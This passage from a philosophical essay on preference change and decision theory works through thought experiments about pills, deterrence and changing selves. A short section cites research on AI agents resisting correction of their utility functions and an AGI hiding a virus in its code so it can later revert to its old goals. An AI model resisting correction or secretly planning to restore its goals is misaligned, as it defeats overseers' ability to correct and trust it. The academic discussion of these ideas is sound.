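Everitt and colleagues noted that a realistic agent would resist its designers' attempts to correct it if they had given it the wrong utility function. People can also have preferences they would be better off without, and by the four steps, a rational person would protect those too.

erratio (2010), in *Gandhi, murder pills, and mental illness*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, set Gandhi beside an invented man called Charlie. Charlie is very depressed. He is certain that life is meaningless and terrible and that it won't improve before the universe ends. A pill would cure him permanently and without side effects, but he refuses it. The cured Charlie would go around believing that everything is fine, and the present Charlie is sure that this is false.

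Charlie and Gandhi refuse for the same kind of reason, since each objects to what his later self would be like. Yet most people would admire Gandhi for refusing and would want to talk Charlie out of his refusal. If the argument justifies both refusals equally, it seems to leave out whatever makes them different.

Charlie may be wrong about the facts, but that would account for only part of his case. His belief that life will never improve is a prediction, which depression may well distort, and the argument is about protecting preferences, not beliefs. In that respect, the cure would simply improve his predictions. But Charlie could agree that he would laugh more next year and still insist that his life would be just as meaningless, and it is hard to see what evidence would refute him. A factual mistake also doesn't make his refusal irrational, since a man who is sure that a pill will deceive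 him has good reason to decline it.

In a comment on erratio's post, a reader called Alicorn wrote that the answer depends on what else Charlie values. If he cares enough about his family, whom his depression harms, his present preferences favour the cure. This may be how some people come to accept treatment, but it gives no reason for treatment to a Charlie who has no such attachments. The same reasoning could lead Gandhi to take the murder pill. erratio imagined a serial killer hiding under Gandhi's bed, and then a researcher, about to complete a disastrous AI, whom only Gandhi could kill. Another reader, Richard Kennaway, objected that almost any means looks justified once the ends are important enough. Alicorn's reply makes each verdict depend on the man's other values, so it doesn't identify a difference between wanting to stay peaceful and wanting to stay depressed.

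An anonymous reader pointed out that Gandhi's strong values, unlike Charlie's, concern the world outside him. This matters at the third step of the argument. A changed Gandhi would kill people, which the present Gandhi ranks very low. But if Charlie thinks that everything is equally pointless, he gives every outcome the same utility, and the loss, u(a) − u(b), is zero whatever he does once cured. Charlie objects only to a false belief in his own mind, and the theorem about realistic agents leaves out preferences of that kind. Strictly, then, the argument gives him no reason to refuse the cure. He is relying on a second-order preference, which needs its own defence.

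The same reader also repaired the parallel by making Charlie a passionate negative utilitarian, who believes that only reducing suffering matters. Suppose this Charlie spends his days persuading people not to have children, because every life contains suffering. If he took the cure, he would stop, and might start a family himself. His pill, like Gandhi's, would then change the world in ways he now opposes, so by the four steps he should refuse it.

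The argument can show that refusing is rational for an agent with certain preferences, but its defenders have to accept that it can't show those preferences are worth keeping. Anyone who thinks that Charlie would be better off cured, whatever he now wants, needs a standard outside his own ranking. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* describes the intuition that a pill can change what you think is right without changing what is right, which implies such a standard. Under the argument, Charlie would have the same kind of reason, a week after the treatment, to refuse a pill that brought the depression back.

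### Whether four hours is short enough

Omohundro's warning was about changes that last for an agent's whole future, but the guest's pill lasts four hours. To see how much this matters, suppose that she goes to a dinner every week, without end, and discounts each dinner by a factor of 0.9 relative to the one before. A permanent pill would cost her 6 at every dinner, or

6 + 0.9 × 6 + 0.81 × 6 + … = 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60.

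The four-hour pill leaves her worse off by 6. She should still refuse it if it offers no benefit, but the benefit needed to justify taking it is much smaller than for the permanent pill. A benefit worth 10 would justify the temporary pill but not the permanent one.

This calculation includes only what happens at the table. Gandhi would need far less than four hours to kill someone, and his victim would still be dead after the pill wore off. The guest could insult an old friend in under a minute. Knowing that a mood will pass is little reassurance if it leads to an act that can't be undone.

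The guest might also prolong the state. Suppose the pill is about to wear off, the dinner is still going, and she has another in her bag. By the ranking she has then, the rest of the evening is worth 10 if she keeps talking and 5 if she goes back to listening. The same four steps that counted against taking the pill at seven o'clock now count in favour of taking a second one. The chess program is in a similar position after it has used the bug. As Everitt and colleagues remarked, it then only has to make sure that nobody restores its old utility function.

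Kennaway pointed out that Greg Egan's short story "Axiomatic" is close to Gandhi's case. A pacifist wants to kill the robber who shot his girlfriend, but killing is against his principles, so he buys a neural implant that makes him believe that people don't matter. The implant works for only a few days, but by the end of the story he intends to get a permanent version. The story describes a coherent possibility, though it isn't evidence of how people behave. A temporary change could lead someone to choose a permanent one, so a pill isn't protected against this risk just because its effect wears off.

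Most people who enjoy a few drinks do go home and sober up. This may be because the drinks change what they want from the evening but not what they want from next week. In that case, they lose nothing they care about by letting the effect fade after the party. A pill that makes the guest want to be a talker is more dangerous to her than one that only makes her want to talk tonight. She can reduce the danger by bringing only one pill. She then loses 6 from the evening, plus whatever she loses by saying things she can't take back.

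## The view that present preferences can recommend their own change

The argument for protecting one's preferences assumes that the guest has the same options whatever she wants. This is often false, because people treat someone differently depending on what they think she wants. Changing her preferences might then get her something she now prefers but can't get while her preferences stay the same.

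The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, discussed an extreme case he had earlier named Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery. A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot his children one by one unless he opens his safe. The police are at least fifteen minutes away. If the man opens the safe, the robber may kill the whole family anyway, so that nobody can identify him. If the man refuses, the robber will probably shoot a child to show that he is serious. The man drinks a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time, then urges the robber to kill the children, because he loves them. Threats and torture are now useless, so the robber can only run, and he has less reason to kill a witness who has lost his mind.

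Parfit thought it was clearly rational to drink the drug, but that what the man does under its influence is irrational. The drugged man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. He benefits from being in this state, but he doesn't need to burn anything to get the benefit if the robber has seen him drink and knows what the drug does.

### Preferences that other preferences would serve better

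The father's drug leaves him unable to pursue his aims. Duncan MacIntosh (1992), in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, instead considered people who stay rational throughout and change what they want. His main example is nuclear deterrence. A government wants as little harm as possible, and an enemy will attack unless it believes the government would retaliate. David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, pointed out that forming a genuine intention to retaliate may be the right thing to do, because it is the best way to prevent harm. But if the enemy attacks anyway, retaliating may only add to the harm.

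MacIntosh proposed that the government should come to prefer retaliation. To adapt his figures, suppose that an attack would cause 50 deaths and retaliation another 50. If the government would never retaliate, an attack is certain, and the expected number of deaths is 50. If it prefers to retaliate and the enemy knows this, the chance of an attack falls to one in a hundred, and the expected number of deaths falls to 0.01 × 100 = 1. So the government does much better by its original preference for less harm if it comes to prefer retaliating after an attack, even though retaliation would cause more harm.

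The new preference has to be fundamental. If the government wanted to retaliate only as a means of preventing harm, it would lose the desire as soon as an attack showed that the means had failed, and the enemy could predict this. So the government needs an instrumental reason to want retaliation for its own sake. People usually want good grades because of what the grades lead to, but in MacIntosh's cases the benefit comes from having the desire.

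MacIntosh (1993), in *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences*, turned this idea into a test. A person's current set of preferences, P, is rational only if no other set, P*, would be more likely to bring about what P aims at. Let V(X) be the expected utility, measured by P, of having the preferences X. Then P passes if

V(P) ≥ V(P*) for every alternative P*.

Most preferences pass easily, because people who want something tend to try to get it.

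The dinner guest's ordinary ranking passed as long as nobody else cared what she wanted. Suppose the host has a job to fill and will offer it only to guests who visibly want to speak. Her ordinary ranking gives 9 to an evening of speaking that ends with the offer, 6 to an evening of listening, and 0 to an evening of speaking that leads to nothing. Without the pill, the host can see that she doesn't want to speak, so the best she can do is 6. With the pill, she gets the offer and ends up with 9. So she has a reason to take the pill that doesn't depend on how much she will enjoy telling her stories at nine o'clock.

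She should still choose the pill with care. MacIntosh recommended the "minimum mutilation" of preferences that gets the benefit, since existing preferences usually serve a person well. A pill that makes the guest want to speak at this table is better for her than one that makes her want to speak at funerals. The worst pill would also make her despise steady work, because she would then turn the job down.

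### Two offers of marbles

MacIntosh used two imaginary offers to show how far his theory goes. In one, you have no marbles and want as many as possible. A man who owns a lot of them is tired of guarding them, so he offers you 5 if you come to want exactly 5, since you would then stop trying to steal more. If you decline, you get none. By your present desire, 5 marbles are better than none, so you should accept, and you will be content when you get them.

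The other offer is the same, except that the man will give you the 5 marbles only if you come to hate marbles. By the time he forces them on you, you will want none. MacIntosh thought you should accept this offer too, because 5 marbles are still better than none, judged by the desire you have when you choose.

It seems odd that a rational person would arrange to be frustrated. MacIntosh replied that you will be badly off only when judged by preferences you don't have yet. He added that your hatred of marbles will pass his test once you have it. Giving up the hatred wouldn't get rid of the marbles, since the man will force them on you anyway.

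MacIntosh also rejected the general principle that a rational person must take her future preferences into account. A young man wants to spend his money on films, but knows that at fifty he will wish he had bought a house. If both preferences count now, MacIntosh argued, the man has to choose as if he preferred films to a house and a house to films, and nobody can follow that ranking. But the man could give each preference a weight and act on the total, much as Pettigrew proposed for Aneri. MacIntosh's better point is that the man needs some reason to care now about getting what he doesn't yet want. The same point applies to the guest's wishes at nine o'clock.

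Another objection is that you can't satisfy a preference by giving it up. By the time the marbles arrive, the desire for them is gone, so there seems to be nothing left to satisfy. MacIntosh answered with the example of life insurance. A mother buys a policy so that her family will be secure after her death, and when the money comes, she no longer wants anything. If wanting something always included wanting to still want it when it arrives, she would have to want to be both dead and alive when the money comes.

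He concluded that a preference is satisfied when the thing it was for comes about, even if nobody still has the preference. Utility, in MacIntosh's narrower use of the word here, requires a person to know that she has something and to want it at the time. A man who inherits the baseball cards he wanted only as a child gets no utility from them, though they satisfy his old preference. MacIntosh thought that rational people aim to satisfy the preferences they have when they choose, whether or not they will get utility from this. (He also denied that you would stop being the same person when you changed your preferences for such a reason.)

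MacIntosh traced these disagreements to three views of what a rational person tries to do. We can add the guest's pill to his examples.

| What a rational person tries to do | Accept marbles she will hate? | Buy life insurance for her family? | Take the pill to get the job? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring about what she wants now, whenever it comes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Have what she wants at the time, over her whole life | Only if lacking marbles she wants is worse than having marbles she hates | No | Yes, unless she much prefers a satisfied evening of listening to a satisfied evening of speaking |
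| Get what she wants now and will still want when it comes | No | No | Yes |

The guest has an easier choice than the person with the marbles because her pill wears off. She wants the job at seven o'clock and will want it again on Monday, when she starts. If the pill permanently took away her interest in the job, she would have a job she didn't want, just as the other person would have five marbles and hate marbles.

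MacIntosh defended the first conception by asking what means-end reasoning involves. A rational person picks what she prefers, acts in ways likely to bring it about, and takes big risks only for things she wants a lot. He argued that anyone who thinks reason requires more must derive it from these principles. The insurance example is good evidence that people can rationally want things they won't be around to enjoy. But someone could accept this and still give weight to the preferences she expects to have later, so the example doesn't settle whether only present preferences matter.

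### Whether anyone can want on demand

Unlike the father and the guest, who each have a drug available, the person in Gregory Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) has to manage without one. An eccentric billionaire offers you a million dollars, to be paid tomorrow morning, if at midnight tonight you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to be paid, and the money would be in your account hours before the time to drink it.

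You would happily spend a day ill in bed for a million dollars, but you know that by tomorrow afternoon you will have no reason to drink the toxin and a good reason not to. If you plan to change your mind after midnight, you don't intend to drink it. The contract forbids you to create another incentive, such as a bet you will lose if you don't drink. You also can't hire a hypnotist or make yourself forget the facts. Kavka concluded that people can't intend whatever they like, any more than they can believe whatever they like, because intentions depend on reasons for acting and beliefs depend on evidence.

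MacIntosh thought that you should come to prefer drinking the toxin. You would then intend to drink it, get the million dollars, and drink it the next day because you wanted to. He claimed that an ideally rational person would change her preference as soon as she saw that it would benefit her, just as someone who sees rain immediately believes that it is raining. He accepted that real people may not be able to do this, and he advised them not to commit to buying a house with money they can't get.

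The comparison with rain is weak. Seeing rain gives you evidence about the weather, whereas the billionaire's offer gives you a reason to want to want the toxin without making it any nicer. That seems different from a reason to want it. MacIntosh considered this objection and replied that in such puzzles, an argument for preferring something is also an argument that the thing is preferable. This reply assumes much of what is in dispute, so someone who doubts that the change can happen directly has little reason to accept it.

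But MacIntosh allowed that a person might need a pill, hypnosis, conditioning or different friends to change her preferences, so his theory doesn't require that she can change them directly. If she needs such a method, she should weigh its drawbacks when deciding whether to change. The guest can use one too, provided the host hasn't attached a condition like Kavka's to his offer.

She might also try pretending. Wapner (2024) considered a version of Kavka's puzzle in which the test can make mistakes, and reported estimates that current lie detection methods correctly identify truths and lies alike about 70 to 80 percent of the time. A host at dinner may be more or less accurate, but suppose he is right three times in four about whether a guest wants to speak.

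- With the pill, her expected utility is 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 0 = 6.75.
- If she speaks without the pill and pretends to enjoy it, her expected utility is 0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 0 = 2.25.
- If she listens, she gets 6 for certain.

She should take the pill, though it is only slightly better than the alternatives. If the host's chance of recognizing a real wish to speak were below two in three, she would do better to listen. If pretending fooled him almost every time, she could pretend and save the cost of the pill.

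### Acting on a change that paid

Suppose it was rational for the guest to take the pill. By half past nine the host has offered her the job, she has accepted, and he has gone home. The pill's effects will last another two hours, and she keeps talking. By her ordinary ranking, she would now be better off listening, so we can ask whether her talking is rational too.

The philosopher David Gauthier believed that an act can be rational because it comes from a disposition that the person benefited from acquiring. He wanted to show that it is rational to keep promises even when breaking them would benefit us more. He argued that people who can't hide their intentions will be left out of useful agreements unless they are really trustworthy. It is therefore in their interest to be trustworthy, and so rational to act that way. Gauthier applied the same reasoning to the robbery and called the father's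 crazy acts rational, pointing out that they help to convince the robber.

This is why Parfit specified that the robber sees the father drink the drug. The acts then do no good, but on Gauthier's view they are still rational because they come from a useful state. Parfit found this very hard to believe.

He also imagined two people on a desert island, neither of whom can hide what they are like. One always carries out his threats, and he uses a bomb to make the other his slave. The slave manages to turn himself into someone who always ignores threats, expecting this to free him. But one day the man with the bomb forgets about the change and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The other man refuses, as he is now disposed to do, and they both die.

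Gauthier at first accepted that the refusal was rational. He later added that the person must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made his life go better. Parfit then changed the story so that the disposition had once saved the man's life and a rescue party had just landed on the beach. The man still has reason to be glad he acquired the disposition, but it would be absurd for him to die over a coconut a few minutes before his rescue. Gauthier could instead require that the disposition be useful at the time of the act, but he would then lose much of his argument about promises, since being trustworthy helps people when they make an agreement but may not help when they have to keep it.

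Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, began from the aim that one's life go as well as possible and asked whether a person's reasons must come directly from that aim. One principle MacIntosh (2022) attributes to him is that it is never rational to act on an intention if you expect to end up worse off than if you had never formed it. This principle allows Kavka's millionaire to drink the toxin, because she is still much better off than if she had never intended to drink it, and it allows the guest to keep talking, because she has the job. It forbids a government to retaliate after its threat has failed.

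Parfit thought Gauthier had confused what a policy requires with what it causes. The father's policy requires him to be insane for a while, and the burnt manuscripts are a side effect. He can be glad he took the drug, knowing it would lead to such acts, and still think the acts irrational. On this view, the guest's good reason for taking the pill doesn't show that she is right to keep talking after the host has left. She needs another reason for that, such as having fun.

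On MacIntosh's theory, which doesn't rely on Gauthier's principle, the woman who speaks acts rationally because speaking is what she now wants most. He can't say the same of the father, who burns the manuscripts because he wants to keep them. If the drug had made the father want the manuscripts burned, MacIntosh would have to call the burning rational. According to MacIntosh, Kavka regarded even a thorough and consistent change of preferences as a corruption, because the later acts are irrational by the person's earlier preferences. MacIntosh answered that the earlier preferences can't be used to condemn the change, since they favoured it.

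### When an artificial agent would change its goals

The realistic agents that Everitt and colleagues studied protected their utility functions, but in that model, changing them couldn't affect how anyone else treated the agents. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) considered artificial general intelligences (machines with broad, human-like reasoning abilities) that have to deal with other powerful agents. They gave three conditions that probably cover most cases in which such a machine would want to change its utility function.

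1. It expects to do better by its old utility function if it changes.
2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Other agents can observe its utility function, at least in part.

They imagined a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which expects its programmers to turn it off. It could promise to respect their wishes, but they would know it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. So it changes its utility function to give their wishes real weight. This change serves its original utility function, because it will make more paperclips if it stays switched on. A machine powerful enough to ignore everyone else wouldn't meet the second condition and would have no such reason to change.

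The guest meets all three conditions, since she expects 9 instead of 6, wants the host's good opinion, and has a face that he can read. But being easy to read can be a disadvantage. Miller and colleagues gave the example of a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. If its defender can't lie, he will announce that it is strong whenever it is, so an attacker who hears nothing knows that it is weak and destroys it. If everyone knows that the defender can lie, the attacker learns nothing from him and only raids the fields, which the defender may prefer. A guest whose pill makes her wish to speak obvious might also find it hard to hide how low a salary she would accept.

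Miller and colleagues also pointed out that a machine could arrange to return to its old utility function later, perhaps by hiding a virus near its own code. Other agents would suspect this and trust it less, so it would gain less by changing. With a four-hour pill, the old ranking returns when the pill wears off. If the host wants someone who will enjoy talking to clients, he has reason to ask what the guest is like on an ordinary workday. Her 9 should already reflect how she will do the job without the pill.

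A series of changes can be more dangerous than a single one. In another of their examples, a machine that wants paperclips and a machine that wants thumbtacks form an alliance, and each changes its utility function to value both equally. They then meet a more powerful machine that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its values. They agree because they expect so many extra thumbtacks that losing all paperclips seems worth it. The paperclip machine now hates the only thing it originally wanted, although each change was an improvement by the utility function it had at the time.

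Miller and colleagues suggested that the machine should have used its first change to give itself a strong aversion to any later change that would be worse by its original utility function. MacIntosh's test doesn't require this safeguard at every step, because the test depends only on the preferences a person has just before each change. The guest could protect herself by telling a friend at seven o'clock which offers she must not accept before the pill wears off.

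### Wanting to want

Someone who takes the pill to get the job wants to want to speak, at least for the evening. We might call this self-improvement because she is becoming what she wants to be, but people can want to have a desire for very different reasons.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), described an addict who craves a drug but wants the craving not to determine what he does. He contrasted this man with a "wanton", who has desires but doesn't care which of them he acts on. Frankfurt also described a doctor who wants to feel a craving for a drug so that he can understand his addicted patients, but doesn't want to take it. Unlike the doctor, who only wants to have a desire, the addict wants a particular desire to determine what he does. Frankfurt called this kind of wish a second-order volition, and he thought that having such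 volitions was essential to being a person.

Richard Jeffrey, in *Preference among Preferences* (1974, later reprinted in his book *The Logic of Decision*), showed how to fit wishes like these into decision theory. In his theory, a person ranks propositions, including propositions about her own preferences. A smoker can rank "I smoke" above "I don't smoke", and also rank "I prefer not to smoke" above "I prefer to smoke". She isn't contradicting herself, because the two rankings compare different things. In the same way, the guest can prefer listening to speaking and still prefer to be someone who would rather speak tonight.

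The guest's second-order preference is derived from her ordinary ranking and her belief about the host, and it will disappear if he fills the job before dinner. The smoker's may be derived too, if she wants to stop liking cigarettes only because of her lungs. But she may also dislike being someone who needs them, and this second-order preference could be fundamental.

We can tell which kind the guest has by asking whether she would still want to be a talker if the host promised her the job anyway. If not, she values the pill only as a way to get the job. If she would, she gains something besides the job by her own standards. Suppose wanting to speak for one evening is worth 1 to her in itself. The pill is then worth 10. If she hates the idea of wanting to speak so much that it counts as −4, the pill is worth only 5, and she should stay quiet and keep her 6. MacIntosh allowed for this, and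 said that someone who cares most about staying true to her present self has no reason to change.

In *Choice, Orderings and Morality* (1974), Amartya Sen suggested that people can use second-order preferences to rank whole preference rankings, for instance by how moral they are. A selfish man could put a more generous ranking above the one he acts on. Sen's main example was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each do what is best for themselves both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. If both cared more about cooperating, both would do better even by their selfish preferences. The useful change in this example is also a moral improvement. In MacIntosh's deterrence example, similar reasoning leads a peaceful government to become vengeful, and it is much less clear that the government has become better.

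A second-order preference doesn't settle that question. Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt in 1975 that a desire about desires is itself only a desire, with no special authority over the others. The guest may want to be a talker because she has thought hard about what she misses by staying quiet, or because her friends tell her that quiet women are dull. A timid man who admires bullies may sincerely want to enjoy hurting people. A pill that made him enjoy it would make him more like the person he wants to be, but also a worse person.

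## The view that earlier and later rankings both count

The guest uses her ordinary ranking to decide whether to take the pill under both the argument for protecting preferences and the argument for revising them. That is the only ranking she has at seven o'clock, but relying only on present preferences can lead to bad choices. A post on the Oxford University Press blog describes someone who loves Disney World and can buy a year's pass that becomes valid when he turns 80. By his present values he should pay a high price for it, even though he expects to care much less about Disney World at that age.

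Relying on later preferences alone can also lead to bad decisions. Pettigrew imagines Fernando, who could sign an agreement that sends a tenth of his pension to effective charities after he retires. He wants to sign, but he knows that by then he will want the money for something else. If only his later preferences counted, he would have to decline, however much he cares about the charities now. So perhaps both the earlier and later rankings should count.

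### Choices that change the chooser

In the 1980s, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit explained in *Opting* why neither ranking obviously takes priority. She used "opting" for a choice that is likely to transform the chooser's beliefs and desires and is impossible or prohibitively hard to reverse. The chooser knows this when she chooses, and afterwards she still measures her life against the option she rejected. Edward VIII may have opted when he gave up his throne for the woman he loved.

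Ullmann-Margalit used the term "rationality base" for the beliefs and desires by which we judge whether a person's choices are rational. Someone who opts exchanges one base for another. The person has to choose by the old base, but the new one will determine whether their later actions are rational, and they can't know in advance what it will be like. Ordinary news changes beliefs too, but a person can work out beforehand what each piece would lead them to believe. Ullmann-Margalit thought opting changes too much at once to be worked out this way, and compared it to a gestalt switch, in which a whole picture suddenly looks different.

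In *Big Decisions* (2006), a later version of the essay, Ullmann-Margalit described a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring when they had them. He eventually had a child, became boring in the same ways, and was happy. He now approved of having a parent's preferences, which he had not wanted beforehand. Because his second-order preferences had changed along with the rest, we can't use them to settle whether he chose rightly. Ullmann-Margalit asked who was judging his choice, and on whose behalf.

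### What remains when the state is familiar

The philosopher L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) raised another difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that, in Paul's sense, a transformative experience teaches a person something she could not have known without it and also changes her core preferences. Paul's main example is becoming a parent. Tasting vegemite for the first time probably teaches a person what it tastes like without changing her core preferences.

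Paul argued that a childless woman can't know what being a parent will be like for her. She therefore can't give it a utility or calculate an expected utility, so ordinary decision theory can't help her choose. In Paul's view, statistics about other parents are too coarse, and a choice based on them would not be authentically her own. Even if the woman knew exactly what to expect, she would have another problem, because she might value being a parent differently once she became one.

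Strohmaier and Messerli (2023) note in *Preference Change* that once a person knows what the experience is like, she only has to ask whether to choose by her present preferences, her changed ones or some combination. A guest who has taken the pill at a dozen dinners knows how an elated evening feels, but that doesn't tell her how much weight to give the preferences she has before taking it and those she has while elated.

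Her first pill was harder to evaluate, though probably not impossible. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) replied to Paul with the example of a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience that nobody can describe, and it seems perfectly rational to look. Reuter and Messerli (2018) pointed out that an unknown may also carry too little weight to affect a decision. Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate this approach with a woman whose decision about having a child depends 40 percent on her partner's wishes, 35 percent on money and 25 percent on what parenthood is like. If her partner wants a child and money favours neither side, having one scores at least 0.4 + 0.175 = 0.575. Not having one scores at most 0.175 + 0.25 = 0.425, however bad parenthood would feel. A guest trying the pill for the first time could reason the same way if she cared more about pleasing her hosts than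 about how she would feel.

Paul proposed that a person can choose a transformative experience for its revelatory value, the value to her of discovering what it is like and who she will become. This might justify taking the first pill. By the twelfth dinner, the guest has little left to discover and needs another reason to take it.

Taking the pill isn't opting either, because she will have her ordinary ranking back by midnight. It is closer to what Ullmann-Margalit recommended to people facing a big decision, breaking it into small, reversible steps. A woman unsure about marrying a man might live with him for a while, and an academic unsure about emigrating might teach abroad for a term. A pill for one evening lets a quiet person find out what being talkative is like. But Ullmann-Margalit also described people who drift, making one small decision after another and seeing only afterwards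 that together they were a big one. She gave drug addiction as an example. A guest who takes the pill every Friday might drift into a different life without deciding to.

### A person as a group of selves

Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a group of selves with different values, who take turns making decisions for all of them. In a 2021 blog post, he compared this to politics, where voters can rationally act against their narrow interests because they give some weight to other people's. The self in charge today may favour its own values a little, but must also consider the selves who will live with the results.

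To combine their values, Pettigrew takes a weighted average. If the selves have utility functions U₁, …, Uₙ and weights w₁, …, wₙ that add up to 1, the value of an outcome x for the whole person is

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x).

Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate this with Anne, who once dreamed of a family, now prefers to travel, and expects to prefer family life if she has a child. Her past, present and future selves each give 2 points to the life they prefer and 1 to the other. With weights of 0.1 for the past, 0.6 for the present and 0.3 for the future, family life scores 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.4 and travelling scores 0.1 + 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.6, so she should travel. But if there are two possible future Annes, each with a weight of 0.15, and one of them gives family life 5 points, family life scores 1.85 and Anne should have the child, even though her present self has twice the weight of her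 future selves combined.

The dinner guest has two rankings to combine. Let a be the weight on her ordinary ranking and 1 − a the weight on the altered one, and suppose for now that the two sets of utilities share a scale. On the pill she speaks, which scores 0 on the ordinary ranking and 10 on the altered one. Without it she listens, which scores 6 on the ordinary ranking and 5 on the altered one. But she never has the altered ranking without the pill, so it isn't obvious that the 5 should count.

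| Which rankings count | Value with the pill | Value without it | The pill is better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, whether or not she takes it | 10(1 − a) | 6a + 5(1 − a) | a is under 5/11, about 0.45 |
| Only those she actually has | 10(1 − a) | 6 | a is under 0.4 |

At a weight of 0.42, the two methods give different results. The evening scores 5.8 with the pill. Without it, the evening scores 5.42 if both rankings count and 6 if only the ordinary one does.

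### Selves who never exist

Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, discussed a person who is thinking of getting married. If he marries, he will prefer being single, and if he stays single, he will prefer being married. Bykvist argued that he should judge each life only by what he would think of it while living it.

Suppose a single man is deciding whether to marry. If he married, he would rate marriage 3 and single life 5. If he stayed single, he would rate single life 4 and marriage 9. Marriage wins by 12 to 9 if we add up all the ratings. Bykvist's rule leaves out the 5 and the 9, because each rates a life he would only be imagining. That leaves 3 for marriage and 4 for single life, so by this rule he should stay single.

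Pettigrew likewise excludes the opinions of selves who would exist only if the person had chosen differently, and with good reason. The guest could take a pill that would make her loathe listening. If merely possible rankings counted, that pill would make a quiet evening worse even if she never took it.

This leaves 0.4 as the better threshold for the guest. (A stricter reading of Bykvist's rule would look only at how she feels during the dinner itself, and would simply compare 10 with 6. But the woman who wakes up the next morning is also leading a life that contains the speech.)

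The exclusion doesn't remove Pettigrew's worry that some preferences are too easy to satisfy. Suppose the guest could also take the pill that makes watching a candle blissful. She scored that evening at 9 on the pill and 2 by her ordinary ranking, so its value is 2a + 9(1 − a) = 9 − 7a. This is higher than the value of speaking when a is above 1/3, and higher than the value of listening when a is below 3/7. So if a is between about 0.33 and 0.43, she should choose the candle over both. If she finds this absurd, she can give her ordinary ranking more weight, but she would then have to refuse the talking pill as well. She can also give it some weight below 1/3 and take the talking pill, but she should still choose the candle if she scored its bliss at 10 instead of 9.

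### Putting two rankings on one scale

These thresholds assume that a point in one column is worth as much as a point in the other. But we are free to halve the altered utilities, which makes speaking worth 5 and listening 2.5. When both rankings count, the pill then wins only if a is under 5/17, about 0.29. When only actual rankings count, it can't win, since 5 is less than 6.

The zero point can matter too. Adding 5 to every altered utility has no effect if both rankings count whichever evening she has, because it adds the same amount to the value of each evening. But if only actual rankings count, the value of speaking rises to 15 while the quiet evening stays at 6, and the threshold moves from 0.4 to 0.6. So Bykvist's rule, though more plausible, needs more information. The guest has to know how much better one outcome is than another on each ranking, and also how good her life is at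 nine o'clock compared with at seven.

Pettigrew fixes the units by matching intervals between the utility functions. The guest might use something that matters to her equally in both states, such as whether the babysitter gets home on time. If the difference between on time and late is 1 on her ordinary scale and 2 on the altered scale, she should halve the altered numbers. But she must be sure that this matters equally to her at nine o'clock, and elation may make everything seem more important, or less. Rescaling both rankings to run from 0 to 1 would avoid this judgement, but then the actual rankings alone could never favour taking the pill.

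Pettigrew thinks that comparing one's own selves is easier than comparing different people, because a later self has a good deal of insight into earlier ones. The guest has an advantage over a prospective parent, since she has been in both states many times. But Strohmaier and Messerli doubt that memory is good enough for this, because they think people are unreliable at remembering both what an experience was like and how they valued it. If people could fully remember a rollercoaster ride, they would only need to go once. The guest could rate the evening at nine o'clock and read her rating the next day, but she would then interpret a "10" by her calm standards rather than the elated ones she used when she wrote it.

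### What weight four hours deserve

Suppose the guest has solved the problem of scales and only has to choose a. If a ranking's weight depends on how long it lasts, the altered one should get about 2 percent, because it lasts four hours out of a week. Then a would be about 0.98, and she should not take the pill. But the whole dinner takes place during those four hours. If the preferences that should count are those she has when the consequences arrive, as Read and van Leeuwen held for snacks, then a is close to 0 for what happens at the table, and she should take the pill.

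Pettigrew instead bases a self's weight on its connection with the self who is choosing. One kind of connection is shared memories and beliefs. By this measure, the guest at nine is much closer to the guest at seven than a woman of 70 is to herself at 30. Another is shared values, and here the pill makes a real difference. Pettigrew argues that people who give a lot of weight to values they don't share will feel alienated from their own decisions. A student is likely to feel this way if he despises people who care about money but studies business because he expects to become one of them.

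On this principle, the self at seven o'clock can't have less weight than the self at nine, because nobody is more closely connected to her than she is to herself. If these are the only two selves in the group, a is at least 0.5. The guest should then refuse the pill, unless speaking is worth more than 12 to her under its influence, rather than 10. But the result depends on what counts as one self. If a self lasts an hour, there is one sober self before the dinner, four talkative selves during it, and many later selves who may also have opinions about what she said.

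Pettigrew also thinks that a person owes some weight to the preferences of past selves whose sacrifices she benefits from. This helps with a problem for the view that people should protect their present preferences, since on that view the elated guest would want a second pill to prolong the state. At seven, she gave up an evening of listening so that her later self could enjoy the evening, and she expected to be sober by midnight. Both the earlier and the elated rankings count in assessing each option, because both selves exist whichever she chooses. If she gives a weight of b to the earlier ranking, another pill is worth 10(1 − b), and letting the state fade is worth 6b + 5(1 − b). She should therefore stop if b is above 5/11. That is a lot of weight to give out of gratitude, so she would still be wise to bring only one pill.

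Pettigrew accepts that none of this determines the exact weights. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objected that Pettigrew's account of rationality requires only that the weights add up to 1, so Fernando could sign the charity agreement or refuse it, depending on a weight he is free to choose. Pettigrew's considerations about connection favour signing, since Fernando is closer to his present self than to the retired man who, in the published version of the story, wants to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. But Burri imagined Fernanda, who wants portraits now and will prefer charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, she should bind herself to the portraits. Burri thought it at least reasonable to give more weight to Fernanda's later values because they are morally better. Pettigrew's theory can allow this, but the moral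 judgement, rather than the averaging, would then decide the case.

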